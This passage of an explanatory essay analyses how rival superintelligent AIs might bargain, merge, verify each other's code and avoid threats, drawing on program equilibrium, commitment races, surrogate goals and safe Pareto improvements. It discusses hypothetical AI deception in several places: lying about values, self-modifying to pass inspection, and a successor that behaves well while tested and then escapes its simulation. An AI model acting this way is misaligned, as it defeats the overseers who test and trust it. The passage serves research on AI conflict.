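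The reply answers Turchin on goals, but each AI still has to trust the other about other facts. For example, A has to believe what B says about its resources and whether it has left copies of itself elsewhere. An AI can also read every line of a program and still not know what it will do. No general method can work this out for every possible program, so the two AIs would have to choose a design they could analyse.

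The reply helps partial adoption much less, because the system that changes already exists. The weaker AI has to inspect a machine that its rival built, runs and could have prepared for the inspection. Freeman suggested that an AI could prove its source code by rebuilding itself from scratch while the other watched, then handing its resources to the new version. If the stronger AI did that, the weaker one could check the new goal as it went in. But the stronger AI would have to shut down its original self and transfer everything it owned, and partial adoption was attractive because it avoided those steps. The arrangement would then differ from a merger mainly in how much of the successor's design came from the stronger AI.

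### Programs that read each other

If two AIs could trust what they read of each other's code, they could cooperate without merging. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) explains mathematically how. Two programmers each decide whether to let the public use their private disk space. They face a prisoner's dilemma, because both do better if both share than if neither does, but each does best by refusing while the other shares. With illustrative payoffs, each gets 3 if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, that programmer gets 0 and the other gets 4.

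If they choose once and separately, each should refuse, because it gets more by refusing, whatever the other does. Tennenholtz instead has each programmer submit a program that can read the other's program before choosing. Suppose both submit the same program, which shares if the two texts are identical and otherwise refuses. Both programs then share, and each programmer gets 3. If one programmer submits anything else, the texts differ and the other program refuses, so the programmer who switched gets at most 1.

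Neither side can gain by changing its program alone, so the pair is an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The promise "I will cooperate if you do" is written into the program as an instruction that the other side can read.

He also proves a general version for any number of players. Each program contains the agreed action for every player and a punishment for each player who might deviate. The punishment holds that player to the lowest payoff the others can force on it. If all the texts match, the programs carry out the agreed actions. If one player's text differs, the others punish that player. These programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it.

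In Dai's example, A can get $89 trillion by fighting and B can get $9 trillion. Programs could therefore support a division of 90-10, 91-9 or 89-11. The theorem shows that the AIs could make any of these agreements hold, but they would still have to bargain over which one to adopt.

The result requires conditions that rival AIs may not be able to meet. The players have to write in the same programming language, and each program has to reach a decision whatever the others contain. Tennenholtz ensures that they do by using a simple language without loops. The program a player shows must also be the one that runs, and Turchin doubted that it would be. Tennenholtz avoids this difficulty by having a shared computer run all the programs. Two AIs at war would first have to build such a computer and agree to trust it.

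A program only selects an action, and something has to carry it out. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to execute the actions they select. If the paperclip AI's program selects "disarm", the AI disarms only if its fleet carries out the order.

Comparing texts is also a very strict test, since a program with one extra space fails it even if it would behave identically. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for this reason. They study programs that run their opponents instead, and so treat two opponents that behave the same way alike. But if each program simulates the other, the simulations may never end.

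Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, describes a way for programs to cooperate without being exact copies. A program cooperates with some small probability, say 1 per cent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and does whatever the opponent does. When two such programs meet, each layer of simulation has a 1 per cent chance of being the last, so the simulation ends after about 100 layers on average. The last layer cooperates and every layer above copies it, so both programs always cooperate. Against a program that always refuses, this one refuses 99 per cent of the time. In the disk space example, refusing would earn the other programmer about 1.03 on average, compared with 3 for cooperating.

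Each program could also search for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperate if it finds one. This works, even though it seems circular, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a particular statement is true if it has a proof, then the system can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate, so each can find the proof it needs and cooperate. Their code can differ, but each program has to be open enough for the other to reason about.

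Dai conjectured that AIs can achieve the same cooperation by reading each other's code as by merging securely. Forum participants worked out the two-player case, modeling a merger as a joint machine to which each player submits a complete joint plan and a fallback strategy for itself. The machine carries out the plan if the two plans match, and otherwise plays both fallbacks. They concluded that this supports the same outcomes as programs that read each other's code, provided that both methods let the players coordinate random choices. Dai preferred to think in terms of merger because it is simpler, and because AIs that all run the same decision procedure can be seen as one machine in several places.

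The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AIs, suggests that such AIs might make credible commitments by deploying subagents that must follow instructions others can audit. A subagent could handle one agreement while the AI kept the rest of its code private. The group also warns that credible commitments could make conflict worse, because several parties could lock in incompatible demands. For example, if two AIs each irrevocably instructed a subagent to accept no less than 60 per cent of what they were dividing, they could not reach an agreement.

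### When no outsider is left to enforce the deal

In a world with many AIs, others could enforce a bargain between two of them. Dai worried in 2008 that no such third party would remain once the AIs had combined into two blocs.

Suppose three AIs, X, Y and Z, hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of all military force. X agrees to adopt part of Z's values, and Z then surrenders its forces to Y for safekeeping. If X breaks its word, it faces an opponent as strong as itself. But if X and Y have already combined, Z has to deal with a bloc that controls 80 per cent, and nobody else can hold the bloc to its promises. A weak AI may therefore get a safer deal by settling early, while there are still outsiders strong enough to enforce it.

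An outside enforcer also has goals of its own. The AI with 30 might keep the forces it was supposed to look after, or accept a payment from the strongest AI to ignore a breach. The enforcer would need a reason to stay honest, such as a share in the combined goal that it would lose if the deal collapsed. A weak third party that both sides trusted could inspect the change and report what it found, but it could not punish anyone.

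If the last two AIs build a successor together, the successor can enforce the deal itself, so the lack of outsiders matters mainly for partial adoption. The table of transfers above suggests that the start would still be dangerous. Until the successor holds substantial forces, it can do little to punish a breach, and the AIs can rely only on the balance of strength between them.

### Giving the successor the agreed goals

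Even if neither parent cheats, they may fail to build the AI they agreed on. They have to know how to give it a particular goal and be confident that it will keep that goal as it becomes more capable. One participant in the 2017 discussion assumed that an agent always knows the goal of an agent it creates. Another replied that every known example suggests the opposite, because people have at best a vague idea of what their children will want.

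*Self-modification as a game theory problem* argues that cooperating with another AI and creating a successor are the same problem. In both cases, an AI has to make sure that another agent will act to fulfil the first AI's goal, even though it can't fully understand an agent as powerful and complex as itself. If so, a good theory of cooperation between AIs would also explain how an AI could safely modify itself. Neither problem could be much easier than the other, so an AI couldn't treat building a successor as a routine step after the negotiations.

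Löb's theorem, which helps two programs cooperate, can also make it hard for an AI to trust its successor. Suppose an AI acts only on what it can prove, and wants a successor that works the same way. It can't examine every decision the successor will make, so it would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent system can't prove this about itself in general, because if it could, it could prove every statement, including false ones. The AI can vouch for a successor that reasons from weaker assumptions, but that successor can vouch only for one that is weaker still. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle.

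*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* offers a partial solution in a toy model, where programs accept or reject proposed successors and count as winners or losers depending on what follows. Its program accepts itself, modified versions of itself, and any program that standard arithmetic can prove to be a winner. One condition is that a successor must not be able to lose in fewer steps than the original. The result assumes that the arithmetic is sound, and the post leaves open how far it generalises. Programs in the model also face a much simpler test than a successor that has to divide a galaxy between two products.

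The parent AIs could settle for strong evidence instead of proof, and test the successor in simulated environments before giving it any resources. A participant in the 2017 discussion thought this could be fairly safe if the parents had far more resources than the successor and gave it no memories of anything outside the simulation. But the participant also thought it would be tricky to pass on values without passing on information about the world. A goal that mentions paperclips, for example, has to include some information about what paperclips are. Turchin pointed out that a successor more capable than its parents might break out of the simulation. It might also work out that it was being tested and behave well until the parents had transferred their resources.

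Turchin expected most AIs to avoid the problem by improving themselves in small ways, such as adding hardware, and to create entirely new agents only when they were short of time. An AI in an arms race might take that risk even if failure was very likely. Two AIs close to war could be in that position. They can gain a lot from a successor, but they may have little time to test it, and each may worry that the other is using the delay to prepare an attack.

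A single AI that improves itself also risks losing its goal. If each new version had a 1 per cent chance of losing it, the goal would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 versions. An AI that still wanted paperclips after many such changes would have some evidence that it knew how to preserve its own goal. But to merge, it would have to install a combined goal that no earlier version had pursued, in a system that another AI helped to design.

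Errors in the successor may also hurt one parent more than the other. If an error led the successor to make only paperclips, the thumbtack AI would get nothing and the paperclip AI would get more than its agreed share. The paperclip AI would have little reason to look hard for such errors, so the thumbtack AI would have to find them itself. If the thumbtack AI is the weaker party because it is less intelligent, it would also be less able to find them.

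## Does willingness to compromise invite threats?

An AI can lose by being willing to compromise, even if every bargain it makes is enforceable. If it concedes more to rivals that could harm it more, its rivals gain by becoming more dangerous. They may also gain by lying about their values, or by committing to a demand before the AI can respond.

### Paying for the power to do damage

In the 2017 discussion under *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, Turchin asked why an AI should merge with a paperclip AI that it could switch off, and said the idea reminded him of Britain's appeasement of Hitler. The participant who had proposed building a joint successor agreed that an AI should switch off its rival if this used no resources, but argued that if a war would destroy an amount X of resources, the AI would do better to merge and use X/2 to make paperclips. Turchin objected that this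 rule gives the paperclip AI a reason to build weapons, because the more a war would destroy, the more resources would go to paperclips.

In the lopsided war described earlier, A would win with probability 0.99 and the fighting would destroy only 0.1 of 100 units. If the AIs equally split what peace saves, B gets about 1.05 units. If B first uses up 1 unit to build a weapon that would make any war destroy a fifth of everything, it is no more likely to win, but its share of the remaining 99 units rises to about 10.7.

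B gains this much from the weapon only because A shares the savings from avoiding war. If A could make a final offer, B would get only what it expected from war, and the weapon would reduce that from about 1.0 units to 0.8. An AI that always drives the hardest possible bargain therefore gives its rivals no reason to make war more destructive, but they still have a reason to get better at winning, because that raises the minimum they will accept.

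The other participant replied that neither AI would have to build anything, because both could predict the outcome of an arms race and settle on that basis at the start. In the example, arming would leave B with 10.7 units and A with 88.3. Both would do better if B stayed unarmed and A gave it between 10.7 and 11.7 units, because they would save the unit the weapon would use up.

This avoids the arms race, but A now makes concessions to B because B could build the weapon. If B needs a special factory to build it, B has a reason to acquire the factory before the talks begin. If the AIs had met earlier, their deal could have covered the factory too, and the same holds for each earlier step, back to the moment when they could first make a binding deal. Before then, neither can offer the other anything binding in return for holding back. The reply therefore removes the incentive to prepare threats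 only from that moment on, and an AI that expects to meet rivals still has a reason to become dangerous beforehand.

Turchin also expected each side to exaggerate its power. One example in the discussion was the wooden missiles that North Korea reportedly showed at a parade. If A also takes into account weapons that don't exist yet, B can exaggerate more easily, because A has to judge what B could build as well as what B already has.

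### Bargaining or extortion?

A might refuse to give B anything for power that B acquired only to win concessions, but it would then have to tell extortion from ordinary bargaining. Slepnev, who proposed drawing the successor's weights by lottery, called this the hardest part of bargaining. He reported that people on the forum had repeatedly tried and failed to find a fair way to choose among Pareto optimal outcomes.

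One possible test for telling bargaining from extortion is whether an AI would carry out the threatened act even with no hope of a concession. A seller who refuses to hand over goods without payment passes, because they would rather keep the goods than give them away. Someone who threatens to burn down a shop usually fails. But the test favours the stronger side. In the lopsided war, A expects 98.9 units from conquering B and would attack even if B could offer nothing, so its threat of war counts as bargaining. B's only effective deterrent is the threat to ruin A's territory while losing, which counts as extortion because B would gain nothing by carrying it out.

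Another test compares the outcome with what the target would have had if the two AIs had never met. Under this test, A's threat of conquest also counts as extortion. But if both AIs want the same galaxy, each would have had all of it without the other. Any division leaves both worse off, so each could accuse the other of extortion.

A third test is whether an AI demands more than its fair share. This test depends on what counts as fair, which is itself disputed, so two AIs could accept the same ban on extortion and still disagree about whether either had broken it.

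### Lying about values and changing them

A weighted combination of goals depends on what each AI wants, so each may gain by misrepresenting its goal. Suppose two AIs use the Nash solution to divide 100 units, and both get nothing without a deal. If each values its share at the square root of the number of units, the solution gives each 50 units. If one convinces the other that it values every unit equally, it gets 66.7.

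If both tell this lie, they get 50 each again, but they may build a successor with the wrong goal. The successor would rather toss a coin to decide which product gets 102 units and which gets none than guarantee 50 for each. Both parents would much prefer the guarantee.

Checking each other's utility functions would expose the lie, but it could also encourage an AI to make the lie true. AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this problem in an exchange with Dai about merging AIs. In his example, an AI demands more cake by falsely claiming that it gets very angry without it. If the other AI insists on inspecting its goals, the first can modify itself to make the claim true and then pass the inspection. In the square-root example, an AI that really came to value every unit equally would also get 66.7 units. By its original values, 66.7 units are worth about 8.2 and 50 are worth about 7.1, so it may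 gain from the change even though its new self will take gambles that its old self would have refused.

Dai replied that the AIs should base the merger on the values each had before it had any reason to change them. They might work these out from records of how each AI was trained, and he thought a superintelligence could probably make a good guess about another's real values. Ngo doubted this because AIs would get better at deceiving as their rivals got better at detecting deception. An AI's behaviour when it was less intelligent may also reveal little about its current values. If it later behaves differently, its values may have sincerely changed, or it may have learned to hide them.

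Another participant suggested that AIs might learn to reveal their internal workings to each other under agreed conditions, as the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies in place. If a flock of geese set off the warning radar, a spy could report that no attack was under way. This openness would expose lies about an AI's present values. But it would not show why the AI has those values, so it would not reveal whether the AI had changed them to get a better deal.

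### Commitment races

An AI can also drive a harder bargain by making itself unable to accept less. Suppose two AIs, A and B, are dividing 100 units, and each can demand either 40 or 60. If both demand 40, they split the rest equally. If both demand 60, they fight a war that leaves each with 10 on average. The table lists A's units first.

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
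| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | 10, 10 |

If A binds itself to demand 60 and B knows this, B does best to demand 40. The roles reverse if B binds itself first, so each wants to commit before the other does. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes agents that care only about consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in and give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect.

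The danger is that each AI will commit without knowing what the other has done. In this game, an AI expects more from demanding 60 than 40 if it thinks there is less than a 25 per cent chance that its rival will also demand 60. If each puts that chance at 20 per cent, each expects 50 units from demanding 60 and 48 from demanding 40, so both demand 60 and get 10.

Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that, long before they meet, modify themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In the earlier example comparing these rules, the thumbtack AI could claim the 50 units its preferred rule gave it and the paperclip AI could claim the 66.7 its own rule gave it, but only 100 were available. If both had bound themselves to punish excessive demands, they would go to war.

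One objection is that intelligent agents would think longer before committing. Kokotajlo replies that they would all benefit from waiting, but each has an individual reason to commit before it learns what the others have done. He also thinks AIs may be more prone than people to these races to commit first, because an AI can make a lasting commitment by altering its code. He does not claim that disaster is likely, and says he is not certain that the problem is a big one.

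A later post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued in April 2025 that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could avoid the trap by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and then claimed only that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

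AIs could try to avoid clashes by making their demands conditional. For example, A could demand 60 unless it found that B had already made an incompatible commitment. But if B expected A to back down, B would have more reason to make such a commitment, so A may prefer to demand 60 unconditionally. Another proposal is to make all commitments provisional for a fixed period, so that each side can revise its demand after seeing the other's. The proposal includes the caveat that the delay could itself start new races.

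### Refusing to give in

If rivals know that an AI never gives in to threats, they have little reason to make threats that would leave them worse off if carried out. In the game above, suppose A never accepts less than 50. B would get 10 by demanding 60 but 50 by demanding 40, so it demands 40.

A softer policy is to give in only some of the time. If A accepted B's demand for 60 units three times in four and fought otherwise, B would expect 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 10 = 47.5 units, still less than the 50 it would get by being moderate. A would expect 32.5 units when it did face such a demand, compared with 10 if it always fought.

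Both policies work only if B knows about them before committing itself. If B has already locked in a demand of 60 because it expected A to yield, A's firmness leads to war. A also has to decide what counts as a threat. An AI that refuses to accept less than what it considers fair may seem to its rival to be making an unfair demand, which is why Kokotajlo's two AIs fight.

### Surrogate goals

Another remedy is for an AI to adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal that gives rivals something harmless to threaten. The AI remains just as likely to give in, but a threat does less harm if someone carries it out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post.

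*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) illustrates surrogate goals with the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes decisions for him. Alice might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Before she makes any such threat, Bob can make his agent care as much about stopping her from burning $100 as about stopping her from spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She is just as likely to get her way, and carrying out the threat still costs her $100.

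Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 in lost business and his agent gives in to 70 per cent of threats. Alice then runs the advertisements after the other 30 per cent, so they cost Bob an average of $300 per threat. If she threatens to burn money instead, he loses nothing when his agent refuses. Similarly, a paperclip AI could come to care about the destruction of an empty moon as much as the loss of a factory, if destroying either would use up the same amount of resources.

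Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about the burned money, or she'll go back to threatening advertisements. Even if she believes it, she has no reason to switch, because both threats work equally well. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to the original kind of threat, but if Alice ignored the surrogate goal, he would have changed how his agent bargained for no benefit. Unlike a policy of never giving in, a surrogate goal doesn't make Alice worse off, and Bob doesn't have to work out who would have won the dispute.

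Oesterheld and colleagues tried to produce this behaviour in agents based on language models, using 101 scenarios. Each scenario contained an ordinary threat and a threat to burn money, both costing the threatener the same amount. They tried a simple prompt, fine-tuning, and a procedure in which the model looks for a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary threat, and responds to the translation. A fourth method used a fine-tuned model for the translation.

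The three steps run in separate contexts, so the model decides whether to give in without being told that the original threat was harmless. If it were told, it might refuse more often, and Alice would then have less reason to switch. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure worked about equally well, and far better than the simple prompt. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects, such as trying to stop money from being burned when nobody had made a threat.

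The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, a model several years old by 2026, and the agents could only give in or refuse. The experiments show that designers can make an agent respond to surrogate threats much as it would to ordinary ones. They didn't test whether a powerful rival would believe the surrogate goal was real, or whether an AI would choose to adopt one.

### Safe Pareto improvements

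A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change in how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off than the original way of bargaining would have, whatever its outcome. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer introduced the general idea in 2022 for people who have representatives negotiate for them. These people could, for instance, tell their representatives to replace a war with the kind of lottery described earlier, without knowing the odds or agreeing on a fair division.

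But making war less harmful can change how the representatives bargain. If a clash in the 40-60 game left each AI with 30 units instead of 10, demanding 60 would be the better choice whenever the chance of a clash was below 50 per cent, rather than below 25 per cent. The AIs might then clash more often.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this by improving every outcome in a way that leaves the players' choices unchanged. One example is a version of Chicken, in which two players each dare or swerve and both suffer if both dare. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose to concede, because swerving always gives it more. But their combined payoff of 8 is higher than the 6 they get when at least one of them swerves, so they can agree to use that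 option and then make payments to each other.

| Outcome | Original payoffs | Replacement payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Neither dares | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff has moved halfway towards 5. In both versions, a player should dare only if it thinks there is less than a one-in-six chance that the other will dare. If they play the new version as they would have played the old one, neither can end up worse off, and they don't have to agree on how they would have played.

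The 40-60 game has no unused value of this kind, because every peaceful outcome already uses all 100 units. Any such rescaling would have to keep the payoffs of 40 and 60 unchanged, so it would also keep the 10 from a clash. For games like this, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose selling the savings to an outsider. If the AIs' demands clash, they keep 10 units each and give the outsider the other 80 instead of going to war. An outsider who puts the chance of a clash at 5 per cent might pay 4 units for this right, so each AI gains 2 units whatever happens, and the stakes between them stay the same.

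The scheme works only if the outsider can't influence what the AIs do, because the outsider gains from a clash. The scheme also can't help two AIs that together control everything, because no outsider would have anything to pay with.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several kinds of safe Pareto improvement on two-player games with random payoffs, using 50,000 games of each size. Allowing payments between the players made improvements of the Chicken kind more common and more valuable, but tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), found that working out whether an improvement exists is computationally hard in some settings.

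### Renegotiation between programs

AIs that prefer different safe Pareto improvements have to bargain over which one to use, and that bargaining can fail too. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial solution for agents that act through programs able to read each other's code.

In this scheme, each side adds a renegotiation step to the program it would have used anyway. The new program checks whether its opponent can also renegotiate. If so, it computes the outcome of running both original programs. If that outcome would be wasteful, and both sides have specified the same improvement on it, they carry out the improvement. Otherwise each does what its original program would have done.

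*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) applies this to two agents negotiating over a successor's values. One demands 50 per cent of the successor's values whatever happens. The other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, both keep their original demands, but if these clash, each tries to take over without using a doomsday device. The agents still haven't agreed on how to share the successor's values, but they have ruled out the worst result.

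Each program can specify a set of acceptable outcomes based on what the other program would do, so the two don't have to specify exactly the same improvement. If the sets overlap, a rule picks an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome there is better for both players. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player has reason to use a program that guarantees that player at least their lowest payoff among all Pareto optimal outcomes. They call these lowest payoffs the Pareto meet minimum.

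They illustrate the guarantee with two AI assistants choosing a time for a meeting. If both assistants pick slot 1, their owners get payoffs of 3 and 1. Slot 2 gives the owners 1 and 3, slot 3 gives them 1 each, and they get nothing if the assistants pick different slots. Each assistant may insist on its owner's favourite slot, in which case no meeting takes place. Renegotiation guarantees each owner at least 1, which is the lowest payoff either owner gets in any Pareto optimal outcome.

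A player risks little by accepting this fallback, because the other player gets no more from it than it would have got by conceding completely. In the 40-60 game, the guarantee would be 40 units each, four times what war would leave them. But the protection is weakest when the AIs can make extreme demands. If either AI could demand all 100 units, giving everything to its rival would also be Pareto optimal. Each AI's lowest Pareto-optimal payoff would then be zero, and the guarantee would add nothing to what it expects from war.

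The proof relies on strong assumptions. Each player must be certain that its opponent won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding the fallback outcomes to its set. Both must know all the payoffs, submit their programs at the same time, and be able to read each other's code exactly. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no higher guarantee is possible in general, because players may fail to agree on anything better than the minimum.

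### Would AIs choose to use these schemes?

A safe Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off if the original demands stay the same, but an AI that expects renegotiation instead of war may demand more. Suppose that without renegotiation, each AI in the 40-60 game would demand 60 a quarter of the time. That makes its rival indifferent between the two demands, and each expects 47.5 units. If renegotiation replaced war with 40 units each, demanding 60 would never yield less than demanding 40, and would yield more whenever the rival demanded 40. Both would then demand 60 every time and get 40, which is 7.5 units less than they expected without renegotiation.

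DiGiovanni compares this problem to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks, and considers two conditions that might prevent the problem. Under "participation independence", an AI makes the same demands whether or not its rival takes part in the scheme. Under "foreknowledge independence", it makes the demands it would have made had it known beforehand that its rival would not take part. The AIs in the last example could meet the first condition by always demanding 60, but they would not meet the second, because they would have demanded 60 only a quarter of the time if they had expected war. Researchers have not settled whether an AI should insist on the second condition before it joins a scheme.

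The timing of a surrogate goal matters for the same reason. An AI that already cares about the surrogate when it decides how much to demand has something to lose. If its predecessor sets the demands first, the predecessor has less reason to limit them, because it knows that any threats will target something it doesn't care about. DiGiovanni notes that surrogate goals may therefore work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

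He also reports a flaw in the 2025 renegotiation program. The program offers its fallback to any opponent that uses the same general kind of program, including one that bargains more aggressively, so an opponent has little to lose by being aggressive. Making the offer conditional on the opponent's restraint appears to fix this, but he had not yet confirmed the fix formally. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument does not require both sides to commit at the same time. That also needs checking, since an AI that moves first might influence what the other does.

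DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs would probably use safe Pareto improvements without special effort, but he worries that earlier decisions could rule them out. Developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. In a companion piece, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), he plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. In his experience, these models reason poorly about the subject even when given substantial background material.

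## Which values resist compromise?

Two AIs could keep every promise, make no threats, and still fail to settle if no arrangement served both better than fighting. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks are easy to reconcile in one respect, because neither minds the other's product and each values any amount of its own. Other goals leave less room for a deal, and some make a deal impossible.

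### Where the gains come from

Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists are a favourable case for compromise. Each side might get 60 from a compromise, instead of an expected 50 from an even contest. In the plan Tomasik describes, the welfarists eliminate 60 per cent of suffering wild animals but choose the ones the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They also keep some copies of everything to preserve diversity.

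To see where the extra 10 comes from, suppose insects account for 60 per cent of the suffering the welfarists want to end but only 40 per cent of what the ecologists want to preserve. Large animals account for the rest of each.

| Plan | Value to ecologists | Value to welfarists |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for complete control | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| Remove half the insects and half the large animals | 50 | 50 |
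| Remove all the insects and keep all the large animals | 60 | 60 |
| Remove all the large animals and keep all the insects | 40 | 40 |

Splitting everything evenly is no better than tossing a coin. Both groups gain when each gets its way on the animals that matter more to it than to the other. But if insects made up 60 per cent of what each group cared about, removing only the insects would give the welfarists 60 per cent of what they want and the ecologists 40, and no plan could give both more than 50.

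A plan can also include things that both sides value. Tasomik suggests that some ecologists might be content with virtual ecosystems without suffering. If a painless simulation of the insects were worth a quarter as much to the ecologists as the insects themselves, it would raise the ecologists' total from 60 to 70 without reducing the welfarists' 60. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, calls something that serves two views at once a "hybrid good". For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could agree to create beings that are very blissful and very wise.

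### Directly opposed goals

Now suppose the ecologists want to keep every wild animal, the welfarists want to remove every one, and both count all animals equally. A plan that keeps 70 per cent is worth 70 to the ecologists and 30 to the welfarists. The two values always add up to 100, so no plan can give both sides more than the 50 that each expects from the contest.

The two sides can gain only as they do in Fearon's model, by saving things that the contest would use up and that both value for other reasons, such as money or lives.

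Tomasik quotes a 2008 proposal of this kind from the philosopher Toby Ord. Charities for and against gun control would each cut some of the spending that offsets the other's and give the money to a cause they both supported. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that did this. He suggests that each side may overestimate how much its own spending achieves, or that the less effective side may not want to accept a ratio other than one to one because doing so would admit that it is less effective.

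Even this gain can disappear if each AI has only one goal. Suppose one AI wants as many paperclips as possible and the other wants as few as possible. They have 100 units of resources, and each unit can make one paperclip. A war would destroy 10 units, and the maximiser has a 60 per cent chance of winning it. War would therefore produce an average of 0.6 × 90 = 54 paperclips. The minimiser would reject any treaty that allowed more than 54, and the maximiser would reject any that allowed fewer. The destruction that usually gives both sides a reason to settle benefits the minimiser here, because it leaves less material for paperclips.

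A merger doesn't help. If N is the number of paperclips, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the successor the goal

U = 0.6N − 0.4N = 0.2N,

so it would make as many paperclips as it could. With equal weights, U would always be zero and the successor would have no reason to do anything.

This complete deadlock occurs only if the two AIs care about nothing else and are risk-neutral. If both disliked risk, both could prefer a guaranteed number of paperclips near 54 to war.

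### Goals with a threshold

Some projects are worth nothing until they are finished. Suppose two AIs each want to build a machine that needs 70 of the 100 available units of resources, and neither has any use for a smaller one. An even split would leave both unable to build their machines, and any other division could satisfy at most one.

As with increasing returns, the two AIs could draw lots for everything, with chances that matched their odds in a war. Whether this is better than war depends on how much war would destroy. If war would leave only 60 units, the winner couldn't build its machine, so both would prefer the lottery. If war would leave 90, the winner would still have enough, so neither AI would have a reason to prefer the lottery.

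Thresholds can also make a deal easier to reach. If one machine needed 70 units and the other 30, both AIs could have everything they wanted. Tomasik imagines egoists who each want one immortal copy of themselves, perhaps with five or ten more as backups. A tiny part of the accessible universe would satisfy each egoist. If she compromises, her chance of getting what she wants is roughly the chance that the compromise holds, which could be far higher than her chance of winning control of everything.

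### Absolute prohibitions

An AI might rank outcomes first by whether a certain act, such as making a robot suffer, ever happens, and consider everything else only to break ties. In another of Tomasik's examples, a company trains its robots with a very effective algorithm that causes them pain, and robot welfarists campaign for a ban. The legislature instead allows the algorithm only when the company shows an ethics committee that it clearly needs it. Campaigners who want less suffering gain a great deal from this law, but someone with an absolute prohibition on robot suffering gains nothing, because some robots will still suffer.

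An AI with such a prohibition would reject the compromise even if it had only a 1 per cent chance of winning a war. The compromise guarantees that the forbidden act will happen, while war offers a small chance of preventing it. No amount of other goods could compensate the AI for giving up that chance.

But a prohibition rules out a settlement only when the rival would rather fight than give up the prohibited act altogether. If the painful algorithm raised the rival's output by only 2 per cent, the rival might readily abandon it to avoid a war.

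People sometimes treat values as sacred in a similar way, for example in disputes over abortion or holy places. Tomasik reports that offering people money to give up a sacred value makes them less willing to compromise, but that they are more willing to trade one sacred value for another. An AI that cared only about outcomes would have no reason to take offence at an offer of money, but an AI with a strict prohibition would refuse the money even if it took no offence.

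### Goals that extend across a border

An AI whose rule is only that it must not create suffering minds can agree to divide territory with a rival that does create them, because the rule applies only to its own conduct. Dividing territory doesn't satisfy an AI that wants nobody to create such minds, because the suffering continues on the rival's side of the border.

Tomasik compares such suffering to pollution, and thinks that people who want to minimise suffering might give others stars and planets in exchange for using painless but slightly less efficient algorithms. Suppose an AI with this goal holds 40 units of resources, each worth 1 to it, and its rival holds 60. The AI counts the suffering in the rival's territory as a loss of 50, so its total is −10. Painless algorithms would reduce the rival's output by 5 per cent. If the AI gave the rival 5 units to switch to them, the rival would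 produce 65 × 0.95 = 61.75 instead of 60. The AI would have 35 units left and no loss from suffering, so its total would rise from −10 to 35.

The buyer has to keep checking that the rival hasn't gone back to the painful algorithms. This is harder than watching a border because it requires access to the rival's territory. Tomasik considers sending inspectors to distant galaxies, but asks what would stop the locals from destroying them.

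Tomasik mentions an alternative in which all parties agree on a "compromise payload" before anyone leaves to settle the universe, and then send the same thing everywhere. Each settlement would carry the agreed restrictions, like a small merger. This works only if the settlers' goals remain stable for billions of years, which he thinks would be very difficult. Payment also gives rivals a reason to adopt offensive practices in order to be paid to stop, which is a form of the threat problem.

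### The offer in *Three Worlds Collide*

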